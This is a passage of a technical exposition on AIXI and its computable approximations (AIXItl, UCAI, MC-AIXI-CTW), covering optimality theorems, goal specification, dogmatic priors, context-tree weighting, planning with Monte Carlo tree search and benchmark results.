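| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | 5 | No, because it does |

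AIXItl discards D during the setup and follows B. It would do better with C, but C's rating is too low.

A program can compute a valid rating by running environment programs one after another for a limited time and adding up the weighted rewards from those that match the history. If no reward is negative, the environments it has not yet reached can only increase the total, so the partial sum is never too high. Hutter uses this to show that provable ratings can get arbitrarily close to the best possible value, given enough time. Other programs may be able to establish a high rating by mathematical reasoning, without running the slow environments that contribute most of the reward.

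### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Let *p* be any program that outputs a rating and an action in every cycle. Hutter's theorem has three conditions:

- *p* has at most *l* bits.
- *p* takes at most *t* steps per cycle.
- A proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that *p* never overrates itself.

The program AIXItl follows then has a rating at least as high as *p*'s in every cycle and after every history. Hutter describes this as AIXItl being "effectively more or equally intelligent" than *p*.

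The theorem compares ratings rather than rewards, and it follows almost directly from the selection of the highest rating. Program C in the table can meet all three conditions, so AIXItl counts as effectively at least as intelligent as C even though C would earn more. Hutter accepts that some programs may find good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them with a high rating. He doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program can produce good actions without some justification, but he concedes that it may be hard to turn that justification into an estimate of expected reward. There may also be programs whose ratings are never too high, but for which there is no proof of this, or only a very long one.

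Switching between programs also causes difficulty because a program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle, like a chess player whose plan nobody else can continue. Hutter expects switching to work best between loosely connected episodes, such as successive chess games.

The computation times are

$$\text{setup: } O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}) \qquad \text{each cycle: } O(2^l \cdot t)$$

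AIXItl's time per cycle contains the same exponential factor as Levin search, but the factor applies once per problem in Levin search and once per action in AIXItl. A delay of days or millennia therefore recurs before every action. The setup takes even longer because it searches blindly through proofs, as Hutter's fastest algorithm does, and Hutter expects a proof about a program to be much longer than the program itself.

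Hutter concludes that a direct implementation of AIXItl could work at best in toy environments. He adds that it will almost certainly be very difficult to eliminate the factor of $2^l$ without giving up universality. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), he was a little more hopeful about small problems, because other researchers had already applied Levin search successfully despite the same factor.

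Code-breaking shows how much these limits matter. Suppose an agent is rewarded for decrypting messages and knows only the public key, which contains the product of two large primes. AIXI needs very little experience to learn to decrypt them, because a short program can factor the number by trying every divisor. That program is far too slow for a real machine. In theory AIXItl could find the factors during its setup, but Hutter says no practical setup time would be enough. This doesn't count against strong orthogonality, since factoring is just as hard for an agent that is paid to do it. It does show that AIXI's high capability is little evidence of what its bounded version can achieve.

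### Replacing the reward with another goal

AIXItl's goal is specified by the expected reward $V_k(p)$ in the proof condition. To give the agent another computable utility function *u*, a designer replaces expected reward with expected utility. The mixture, the rules of logic, the limits and the choice of the highest rating stay the same. If *u* is never negative, the optimality theorem still holds, with proofs about *u* instead of reward. AIXItl is therefore goal-parameterized and supports design-time orthogonality for every goal of this kind, as far as ratings can support it.

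The existing proofs do not carry over, however. A proof that a program never overrates the number of green lights it will bring about does not show the same for red lights. When *u* changes, AIXItl has to search all the strings again for proofs of a different statement. So the goal can change during the agent's life, but AIXItl must then repeat the setup.

There are two ways around this. First, the designer can keep the original version, in which the environment supplies the reward, and change the reward rule. The old proofs still hold because they apply to any rewards the environment supplies. But the agent then has to learn the new rule from experience, as AIXI does.

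Alternatively, the designer can give every candidate a description of *u* as an extra input and require a proof that its rating is valid for every utility function in a chosen class, so that a single setup serves the whole class. A specialist could still qualify by rating itself 0 for every goal except its own, although it would need extra code to recognize that goal. AIXItl could have runtime orthogonality for this class, but it would be good at a goal only if some candidate were good at it and could justify a high rating within the limits.

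These designs differ in how much computation a goal requires. If the goal is not part of the input, a competent program usually has to contain some description of it to choose actions and justify its rating. Suppose the best program for a simple goal is 50 bits long, and a program for an equally achievable but less regular goal needs 10 more bits to describe the goal. AIXItl must then raise *l* from 50 to 60, which multiplies the time per cycle by 1,024. If the proofs also become 10 bits longer, the setup time grows by at least the same factor. A goal that takes longer to evaluate has a milder effect because it only requires a larger *t*, and computation time is proportional to *t*.

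An agent working for pay could receive the 10 bits as instructions, while an agent with the goal in its own code would need a search 1,024 times as long. A designer who already knows the goal can avoid most of this extra search by supplying the goal as an input. Hutter notes that extra knowledge can come in the first few cycles in any format, as long as a short program can interpret it, and the same should apply to a goal. The agent then needs only the code for reading the description, which the hired agent needs too. The doubling is thus a consequence of finding goals by blind search through programs, which weakens it as a counterexample to strong orthogonality.

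### Utility functions that allow good ratings

A valid rating is useful only if it can come close to the true value. A program could always rate itself at the lowest possible utility, and AIXItl would then choose at random. The ratings can improve towards the true value only if a computer can approximate that value from below.

Negative rewards interfere with both the approximation from below and the timer. AIXItl rates a program 0 if it runs out of time. If every reward were negative, 0 would be the highest rating, and AIXItl would follow the programs that had failed to answer. The designer can easily fix this by using the lowest possible total instead of 0. The approximation from below is harder to restore, because some environments in the mixture stop producing percepts.

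Wyeth and Hutter show that the outcome depends on how the agent values a history that breaks off. One option is to treat the break as death and count only the rewards received so far. Another is to treat it as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst possible continuation. They express this with a Choquet integral, which calculates an average when the probabilities do not add up to 1.

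Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 in every cycle, and the cycles are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An endless history is worth −1. If the history breaks off after the first cycle, it is worth −0.5 on the death interpretation, so the agent prefers its history to end early. On the worst-case interpretation, the shortened history is also worth −1, so the agent is indifferent. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations agree because the worst continuation is a series of zeros.

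With the worst-case interpretation, a computer can approximate the expected utility from below for every continuous, non-negative utility function that can itbe approximated from below. Wyeth and Hutter say that this can help to prove that AIXItl's behavior converges to AIXI's, depending on the strength of the proof system, as it can for ordinary rewards. The non-negativity requirement is also less restrictive than before, because a designer can make any utility function with a lower bound non-negative by adding a constant to the utility of every endless history. This raises the utility of the worst continuation of every broken-off history by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same.

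Under the worst-case interpretation, a broken-off history is worth no more than its worst continuation, so the agent can never prefer a break to every continuation. This rules out one type of goal, a small exception to orthogonality. An agent could still have the goal of being switched off if being switched off appeared in its history as an endless series of blank percepts. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which interpretation is right. They know of no strong argument that a program's failure to produce percepts corresponds to a chance of death, and they admit that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

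### Other ways to make AIXI computable

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) removes the limits on time and length. Its agent, UCAI, considers only environments written in a language whose programs always finish, such as a typed lambda calculus. There are infinitely many of these environments, but UCAI can calculate each action's value to any desired precision by using arithmetic on streams of digits. Katayama also adds small random amounts to the environments' weights, so the probability that two actions have exactly the same value is zero. UCAI can then choose the best action exactly.

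Katayama treats AIXItl as an agent that limits the length and running time of environment programs. That description fits Hutter's time-limited mixture better than the self-rating version, so the mixture is the version that UCAI clearly goes beyond. UCAI can use environments of any length, and its language can imitate a Turing machine with any given time limit. However, no single language of this kind includes every computable environment. UCAI is also computable but not bounded, since a calculation that always finishes may take longer than any machine will last.

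Katayama allows negative rewards in UCAI and says that only AIXItl requires rewards to be zero or more. When every environment always produces a next percept, no probability is missing, so over a fixed number of cycles, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of all policies equally and cannot change the agent's choice. The difficulty with negative goals therefore comes from the programs in the universal mixture that may never produce another percept, and has little to do with the goals themselves.

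Schmidhuber's speed prior is a milder alternative to a strict time limit. It gives an environment less weight the longer its program is and the longer it takes to run. Slow environments get little weight, but they are not excluded at a chosen *t*. The speed prior changes only the agent's beliefs, so an agent that used it could get its goal from the same source as AIXI does.

### Dependence on the universal machine

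The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so do the weights in the universal mixture. This hardly matters for prediction, because translating a program into another language adds no more than the length of a translator, so the limit on the number of mistakes changes only by a constant. In 2000 Hutter expected that AIXI would also depend only "slightly" on the universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that it can depend on the machine completely.

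Leike and Hutter's main example there is a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as "always press left", they define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. They then construct a universal machine that gives this environment about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture the remaining 1%. An agent that deviates can expect a reward of at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the ordinary mixture predicts a reward of 1. So AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. It never discovers its mistake, because the dogmatic environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions until the agent deviates.

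In one example, the agent has to predict a series of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The prior has no effect if the horizon is a single cycle, because the penalty it predicts for deviating from the policy affects only later rewards.

Such machines are hard to rule out as unnatural. In this example, programs for the ordinary machine need only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, so the dogmatic machine isn't unusual by that measure. Leike and Hutter say these machines should count as unnatural, but report that the search for a natural universal machine has not succeeded. Limiting the length of translators does not solve the problem, since someone still has to choose which machine to compare the others with.

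These results weaken the main arguments for calling AIXI the best agent. One argument uses a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter. It averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted as in the universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine, but if the machines differ, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the measure uses a suitable machine.

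Another argument is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards exactly the choices on which the policy differs from the rival. Pareto optimality also doesn't imply good performance in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with prior knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

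An agent that explores more can escape a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter give the example of BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum on any universal machine. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also achieve this kind of optimality by falling into a trap where every policy is equally bad.

AIXItl has the same weakness as AIXI because its ratings estimate expected reward under the same mixture. With the dogmatic prior above, no program that deviates from the policy can have a valid rating higher than about 0.01. Once a program that follows the policy has a higher provable rating, AIXItl will follow the policy too. "The best program within the limits" therefore means the program with the highest provable rating on a chosen universal machine. On a different machine, a different program may be best,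 even with the same goal and limits.

The choice of machine can also favor one goal over another. Suppose an agent can press left or right to light a lamp. Right always gives green, and left gives green or red with equal probability. But the agent has a dogmatic prior that the lamp will stay red forever once it presses right. If its goal is green, it will keep pressing left and get green only half the time, when right would always give it green. If its goal is red, it will press right because it expects red forever, see green, and learn that its belief was false. It can then return to left, the best button for red, having lost only one cycle.

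Both agents use the same formula and start with the same belief, but that belief severely harms one agent's performance and barely affects the other's. AIXI's formula can be applied to either goal, but the agent will be highly capable with either one only if its prior suits both. Neither the formula nor AIXItl's optimality theorem guarantees that it does.

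## How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts, plans and receives its goal

AIXItl is impractical because it searches blindly through programs. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) avoids that search. It keeps the form of AIXI's equation and replaces the two computationally demanding parts with algorithms that an ordinary computer can run. The resulting agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with context-tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

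Like standard AIXI, the agent gets its goal through a reward in every percept. But its predictor's short memory and its planner's short horizon both restrict the goals it can pursue.

### Prediction suffix trees

CTW predicts a string of bits one bit at a time. Its models are prediction suffix trees, which give a probability for the next bit based on the most recent bits, called the context. The length of the context can vary. Veness and colleagues use this example:

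- If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, the probability is 0.3.
- If the last two bits were both 0, the probability is 0.5.

After 1110, the second rule applies, so the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3. In the tree, the root branches on the last bit, the next level branches on the bit before it, and each rule is a leaf. The branch for a last bit of 1 ends early because earlier bits don't change the prediction there.

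When a context tree's branches stop early, there are far fewer numbers to learn. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) describes a process with three symbols and a memory of five. A full table of its behavior requires 486 numbers, but a tree with 13 leaves requires only 26.

The agent knows neither the probabilities at the leaves nor the shape of the tree. For the probabilities, CTW uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. If a context has occurred before, and *a* zeros and *b* ones followed it, the estimate is

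$$P(\text{next bit is } 1) = \frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

With no data this gives 1/2, and after two ones and no zeros it gives 5/6. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so neither bit value is ruled out. Multiplying the successive estimates gives the probability of all the bits that followed a context. For two ones this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and for two ones and two zeros, in any order, it is 3/128.

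### Averaging over all trees

CTW averages over every tree up to a maximum depth *D*, with more weight on simpler trees. Each tree's shape is written as a binary code that starts at the root and has a 1 wherever the tree splits and a 0 wherever it stops. Branches at depth *D* have to stop, so they need no bit. A tree whose code has Γ bits gets the weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, much as a program $q$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ in the universal mixture. If *D* is 3 or more, the tree above has the code 10100, so its weight is 1/32.

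A computer could not average over the trees one by one. There are 5 trees of depth up to 2, 26 of depth up to 3 and 677 of depth up to 4. For a depth of 96, a common setting for MC-AIXI-CTW, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits.

Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, found a way to calculate the exact average without listing the trees. The computer keeps a single tree that can branch everywhere down to depth *D*. Each node *s* stores how many zeros and ones have followed its context. Let $K_s$ be the KT probability of those bits. The weighted probability of the node is

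$$P_s = \begin{cases} K_s & \text{at depth } D \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{2} K_s + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{0s} P_{1s} & \text{above it} \end{cases}$$

where 0*s* and 1*s* are the contexts that are one bit longer. The first term means "stop here" and the second means "split further". Each of these choices contributes a factor of 1/2, so together they produce the weight $2^{-\Gamma}$. The two factors in the second term are themselves sums over smaller trees, and multiplying them gives one term for every pair. The value at the root therefore includes every tree exactly once.

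When a new bit arrives, only the nodes for its current context change. They form a single path from the root to depth *D*, so the computer updates *D* + 1 nodes, or 97 if *D* is 96. The time per bit is proportional to the depth, even though the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with it. Kontoyiannis and colleagues generalized the weights so that the chance of stopping need not be one half, and analyzed about four million recorded samples of neural activity using memories of up to 1,500 symbols.

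### A depth-2 example

Suppose *D* is 2 and the string is 0011001100. The first two bits serve as the initial context, so the tree learns from the other eight. In this pattern, 1 followed the contexts 00 and 01 both times, and 0 followed 11 and 10 both times. (The contexts here are in the order in which the bits arrived.)

1. At depth 2, the same bit has followed each context twice, so each of the four nodes has the probability 3/8.
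2. At depth 1, two zeros and two ones have followed a last bit of 0, so stopping there gives 3/128. Splitting gives 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64. The average of the two is 21/256, and the node for a last bit of 1 has the same value.
3. At the root, the four zeros and four ones give 35/32,768 for stopping. Splitting gives (21/256)². The average is about 0.0039.

There are only five possible trees, so it is easy to check this result directly.

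| Tree | Initial weight | Probability of the eight bits | Share of belief afterwards (rounded) | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no context | 1/2 | 0.0011 | 14% | 1/2 |
| Uses the last bit | 1/8 | 0.0005 | 2% | 1/2 |
| Uses a second bit only after a 0 | 1/8 | 0.0033 | 11% | 5/6 |
| Uses a second bit only after a 1 | 1/8 | 0.0033 | 11% | 1/2 |
| Always uses two bits | 1/8 | 0.0198 | 63% | 5/6 |

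Multiplying the weights by the probabilities and adding the results again gives 0.0039. After eight bits, the tree that fits the pattern best already has most of the posterior weight, and the mixture assigns probability 0.75 to the next bit being 1. CTW gets the same answer by updating three nodes.

Willems and colleagues proved that this averaging adds little to the length of a compressed file. If the three-leaf tree from the first example generates 1,000 bits, a file compressed with CTW's predictions is at most about 23 bits longer than the ideal for someone who knew the tree and its probabilities. Five of those bits are for the shape of the tree, about 16 are for estimating the three probabilities, and 2 are for the compression itself. Increasing *D* from 3 to 96 doesn't increase this limit.

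### Actions and percepts

An agent needs to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. Veness and colleagues encode each action and percept as a fixed number of bits. They add the action's bits to the context, but the trees do not predict them or count them as data.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier paper by the same team, used a single tree for all the bits of a percept. Limiting the tree's depth may make it hard to determine whether the next bit belongs to an observation or a reward. The later version has a separate tree for each bit. The tree for the *i*-th bit uses the last *D* + *i* − 1 bits, which include the earlier bits of the same percept, so all the trees reach back to the same point in the history.

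One test problem for MC-AIXI-CTW is the cheese maze, in which a mouse searches a small maze for cheese. The mouse has four possible moves, encoded in 2 bits, and a 4-bit observation shows which neighboring cells are walls. The reward, encoded in 5 bits, is 10 for finding the cheese, −1 for an ordinary move and −10 for bumping into a wall. The agent therefore has nine trees, one for each observation and reward bit, and each new percept updates 909 nodes.

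### Planning with sampled futures

The mouse plans eight cycles ahead. Each cycle takes 11 bits, so an exhaustive planner would have to consider $2^{88}$, or about 3 × 10^26, possible futures. ρUCT, the planner in MC-AIXI-CTW, samples a small number of them instead. It extends UCT, an algorithm by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, to agents that do not know their environment.

ρUCT builds a search tree, which is separate from the context trees. Each node represents a possible future history and stores the number of visits and the average reward after it. A simulation has four stages:

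1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, the planner chooses an action, draws a percept at random from the context trees' predictions, and repeats this until it leaves the part of the search tree it has already built.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a node for the new history.
3. **Rollout.** It chooses actions at random until it reaches the horizon, again drawing the percepts from the context trees.
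4. **Backup.** It adds up the rewards and updates the averages at all the nodes it passed through.

In the selection stage, the planner tries each action once and then takes the one with the highest upper confidence bound:

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after taking action *a* in history *h*, *T* counts visits, *m* is the number of cycles left to plan, and *α* and *β* are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The first term favors actions that have done well, and the second favors actions the planner has rarely tried. Suppose one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 80 visits and another has 0.5 after 20. If the constant *C* is 0.3, their bounds are 0.67 and 0.64, so the planner selects the first. If *C* is 1, the bounds are 0.84 and 0.98, so it selects the second.

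During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees on the imagined percepts as if they were real, so it can take into account what it would know at each later step. It reverses these updates after each simulation. When its planning time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average reward across the simulations. In each cycle of the cheese maze, it runs 500 simulations while it is learning and draws at most 4,000 percepts.

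In principle, a planner like this explores whenever the reward it expects from the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it. But it counts only rewards that arrive before the horizon, so Veness and colleagues also make the agent act at random some of the time. In the cheese maze, the probability of a random move starts at 99.9% and falls to 37% after 10,000 cycles and less than 1% after 50,000.

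### What remains of AIXI's formula and guarantees

If ρUCT had unlimited time, the agent's choice in cycle *k*, planning up to cycle *n*, would be

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} (r_k + \cdots + r_n) \sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)} \Pr(e_{1:n} \mid M, a_{1:n})$$

where *M* stands for a set of trees, one for each bit of the percept, and Γ(*M*) is their total code length. This is AIXI's formula with trees in place of programs. ρUCT estimates the alternating maxima and sums by sampling. The sum of rewards keeps its form, but it covers a few cycles instead of the rest of the agent's life.

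Weaker versions of the guarantees still hold. For prediction, Veness and colleagues assume that the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, that this dependence never changes, and that the trees are deep enough to represent it. The total expected squared error then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero. For planning, the probability that ρUCT picks an action that is inferior under the agent's own model and horizon goes to zero as the number of simulations grows.

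*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* also argues that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in the long run, provided that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The paper acknowledges that this argument isn't completely rigorous. The theorem behind it covers mixtures of countably many environments, whereas the KT estimator averages over a continuous range of probabilities. The theorem also applies to an agent that plans to the end of its life, which would require too much computation for the implemented agent.

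Since the reward is part of the percept, these conditions also apply to the goal. The agent is guaranteed to learn a reward rule only if the rule depends on recent cycles in a fixed way.

### How the reward reaches the agent

The test environment calculates the reward, adds a constant to keep it from being negative, and sends it as an unsigned whole number. In the cheese maze, the rewards −10, −1 and 10 become 0, 9 and 20. The constant does not change which plan is best because context trees, like the environments in Katayama's UCAI, always predict another percept. The trees learn when each reward bit tends to be 0 or 1. During planning, the agent samples reward bits from the trees, converts them into numbers and adds them up.

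MC-AIXI-CTW therefore contains no description of its goal apart from the range of possible rewards. Its learned information about the goal is stored in the counts at the nodes of the reward trees. As in standard AIXI, the agent has to learn any new reward rule from experience, and its old counts can slow this learning. If a reward bit has been 1 a thousand times in some context, it takes a thousand zeros in that context to return the KT estimate to one half. Nodes for longer contexts can adapt sooner, because those contexts may include rewards that would not have occurred under the old rule.

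### Goals that depend on old events

In the cheese maze *D* is 96. When the agent considers a move, the 96 bits consist of 2 for that move, 88 for the eight cycles before it and 6 from the cycle before those. The agent's memory is thus a little over eight cycles. The same calculation for other test problems gives:

| Problem | Bits per cycle | *D* | Complete past cycles in the context | Planning horizon in cycles |
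|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 11 | 96 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 96 | 23 | 12 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 64 | 2 | 9 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 8 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Pac-Man with a limited view | 26 | 96 | 3 | 4 |

Two past cycles are enough for tic-tac-toe because the observation shows the whole board. In the 4 × 4 grid the observation never changes, so the agent can work out where it is only from its past moves and rewards.

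In a hypothetical task with the same settings as the cheese maze, a high or low tone sounds at random. A light then shows that two levers are about to work, and five cycles after the tone the agent can press one of them. The left lever gives a reward of 10 if the tone was high, and the right lever gives 10 if it was low. Nothing else gives a reward. The trees can learn this goal because the tone is still in the context when the agent chooses.

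If the delay is 20 cycles, the tone is no longer in the context. The trees then predict that each lever will be rewarded half the time, so both have an expected reward of 5. The agent will do no better than chance, no matter how long it practices or how many simulations it runs. It can learn only the first goal, even though both goals have the same form and use the same levers.

Even the first is harder than it looks, because a context tree can only reach an older bit by branching on all the bits that arrived after it. Four actions come between the tone and the choice of lever, and each can take four values. An agent that varies its behavior may have to learn each of the 256 possible action sequences separately for each combination of two tones and two levers, or 1,024 cases. With a delay of eight cycles there are 65,536. Veness and colleagues warn that the agent needs a prohibitive amount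 of experience if only a large tree can predict its environment.

An old event can still affect the agent's predictions if it leaves a recent trace. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in every cycle in which the number of green lights in all earlier cycles is even, and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on the agent's whole history, but predicting it requires only one cycle of memory, because the previous reward shows whether the count was even and the previous observation shows whether it has changed since. If the same reward comes only every 20 cycles, the trace is gone and the agent cannot learn the rule.

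In the tone task, the agent could in theory create a trace itself by behaving differently after high and low tones until the levers work. But it has no reason to do so, because it plans only eight cycles ahead and the reward is 20 cycles away.

CTW does not need a fixed depth. *The context-tree weighting method* (Willems, 1998) shows how to make the depth infinite while storing fewer than two records per bit of data. Veness and colleagues note that predicting a bit could then take time proportional to the length of the history. Infinite depth would make the task with the 20-cycle delay possible but extremely slow, since there are about 3 × 10^11 possible sequences of 19 actions.

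They also suggest a more practical solution, which is to let the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history. If the first question is whether the last tone was high, the length of the delay no longer matters. But the designer has to choose questions that suit the goal, so a predictor built for one goal may be bad at learning another.

### Limits from the reward coding

Five bits can represent 32 different rewards, which with the constant of 10 are the whole numbers from −10 to 21. The environment therefore could not send a reward of 25. A designer can use more bits or rescale the rewards to code any finite set of values, but the agent still cannot receive rewards without an upper limit or with unlimited precision.

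Encoding rewards in more bits also shortens the agent's memory. If the rewards in the cheese maze took 12 bits instead of 5, each cycle would take 18 bits, and the same 96 bits would cover five past cycles instead of eight. The tone task with a five-cycle delay would just fit, but one with a six-cycle delay would not fit reliably. The designer would have to increase *D* to restore the memory, which would lengthen the computation time.

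The reward coding affects what the agent expects before it has any experience. The agent initially treats every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 32 rewards are equally likely and it expects an average of 5.5 per cycle, in a maze where most moves give a reward of −1. A sixth reward bit would raise this expectation to 21.5 without changing the actual goal.

### Limits from the planning horizon

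Some goals are easy to predict but too distant to plan for. For example, an agent in a corridor can walk or wait. Waiting gives a reward of 0, and each step gives −1, except the step that reaches the cheese, which gives 20. Every cell has a different pattern of walls, so the trees can learn exactly what each step does.

An agent with a horizon of eight cycles will walk to the cheese if it is five steps away, for a total reward of 16. If the cheese is 12 steps away, walking there would still earn 9, but the agent considers only the first eight steps, which give a total reward of -8, so it waits. It would wait forever unless random exploration took it at least four steps closer.

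A designer could reward each step towards the cheese, so that some of the reward falls within the horizon. However, this changes the goal. If stepping forward earned a reward of 1 and stepping back had no penalty, the agent could keep earning rewards by going back and forth.

With few simulations, the agent can also miss rewards within the horizon. Suppose only one sequence of eight moves earns a reward and the first seven moves give no hint of it. With four possible moves there are 65,536 sequences, and 500 simulations can try less than 1% of them. If the agent instead earns some reward for each move that brings it closer, the planner can concentrate on promising sequences. The way a goal distributes rewards therefore affects how far ahead the agent can plan effectively.

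### Computing the goal inside the planner

Some of these limits would disappear if the agent could calculate utility instead of predicting reward. A designer could remove the reward trees and give the planner a utility function, as Wyeth and Hutter do for AIXI. The context trees would then predict only observations, and the planner would use the function to score each simulated history.

In the tone task, such a planner could look up the tone in its stored history and press the correct lever whether 20 or 20,000 cycles had passed. It would not need to learn the rule from experience or fit its utilities into five bits. Without the reward, each cycle in the cheese maze would take 6 bits, so the 96 bits would cover 15 past cycles. The designer could also replace the goal without making the agent's predictions out of date.

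The modified agent would still have to predict the events its utility function scores. If the tone determined which of two doors would open 20 cycles later, and the utility function gave a high score for being at the open door, the agent would have the same problem as before. It would also still plan only as far as its horizon, so it would not walk to the cheese at the end of the 12-step corridor.

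## What the implemented approximations achieved

MC-AIXI-CTW is an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. In 2010 it reached or came close to the best possible score on eight small problems, and it learned to play a simplified Pac-Man reasonably well. Later tests showed that it learns slowly, and nobody has yet extended it to handle much larger problems.

### Nine test problems

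Veness and colleagues used problems with simple rules, but the agent had to learn those rules from scratch. Two of them were the cheese maze and the 4 × 4 grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a corner and then restarts in a random cell. The others were:

- **Corridor maze.** The agent starts in a row of four cells and earns 1 when it reaches the third. Every observation is the same.
- **Tiger.** One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 and opening the other earns 10. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.
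- **Extended Tiger.** The agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated, but must stand up before it can open a door. The gold is worth 30.
- **Tic-tac-toe.** The opponent moves at random. A win earns 2 and a draw 1, while a loss costs 2 and an illegal move 3.
- **Biased rock-paper-scissors.** An opponent that has just won with rock plays rock again. Otherwise it chooses at random. A win earns 1 and a loss costs 1.
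- **Kuhn poker.** The game has three cards, and each player can only bet or pass. The opponent plays a Nash equilibrium strategy, against which the agent can earn at most 1/18 per round on average.
- **Partially observable Pac-Man.** The agent collects food in a maze with four ghosts, but senses only what is near it or in its line of sight.

After the agent had learned for a period, Veness and colleagues turned off its random moves and averaged its reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows what the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on a workstation with eight processor cores. It leaves out Pac-Man, whose best possible score is unknown.

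| Problem | Bits for action / observation / reward | Cycles of experience | Simulations per cycle | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 1 / 1 / 1 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2 / 4 / 5 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 2 / 2 / 7 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 2 / 3 / 8 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
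| 4 × 4 grid | 2 / 1 / 1 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 / 18 / 3 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 / 2 / 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 1 / 4 / 3 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent learned a strategy that isn't obvious. While the opponent is choosing at random, every move earns 0 on average. But if the agent plays scissors, it loses to rock a third of the time, and the opponent then plays rock again, so the agent can win the next round for certain with paper. Always doing this gives one certain win in every four rounds on average, for an average score of 0.25 per round, which is what MC-AIXI-CTW scored. If the agent always played paper, it would never lose to rock and would average 0.

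In Tiger, the agent has to learn to listen more than once. If it opened a door after one report, its average reward would be 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching reports, it would choose the right door about 97% of the time, so opening a door would earn 6.7 on average. Veness and colleagues report that problems like this, which require a lot of planning, required the most search. Kuhn poker needed little search but five million cycles of experience, probably because luck affects each round much more than strategy does.

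These tests are weaker evidence about planning than about prediction. Veness and colleagues paired the same context trees with a simpler planner, which tries each action and then simulates random moves. This version scored almost as well on most problems. The main exception was Extended Tiger, where it averaged −0.97, close to what an agent would get by listening forever. Veness and colleagues suggest that the test problems depended more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

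### Comparison with other learners

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learners. U-Tree groups histories into a small number of states and splits a state when this improves its prediction of future reward. Active-LZ predicts with a method related to Lempel–Ziv file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem in the comparison.

Active-LZ learned much more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW. In their earlier paper, Veness and colleagues reported that MC-AIXI-CTW played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while the published results for Active-LZ were still below the optimum after 100 million. Active-LZ could not be run on tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it goes through every possible percept in each cycle, and the board alone has 19,683 possible observations. MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't need to go through them all because it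 predicts a percept one bit at a time.

U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. Its settings allowed 50,000 cycles within two days of training, a hundredth of the experience MC-AIXI-CTW needed for poker. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it for each problem. They were therefore comparing their own agent with their own version of a rival, although they published the code for all three agents.

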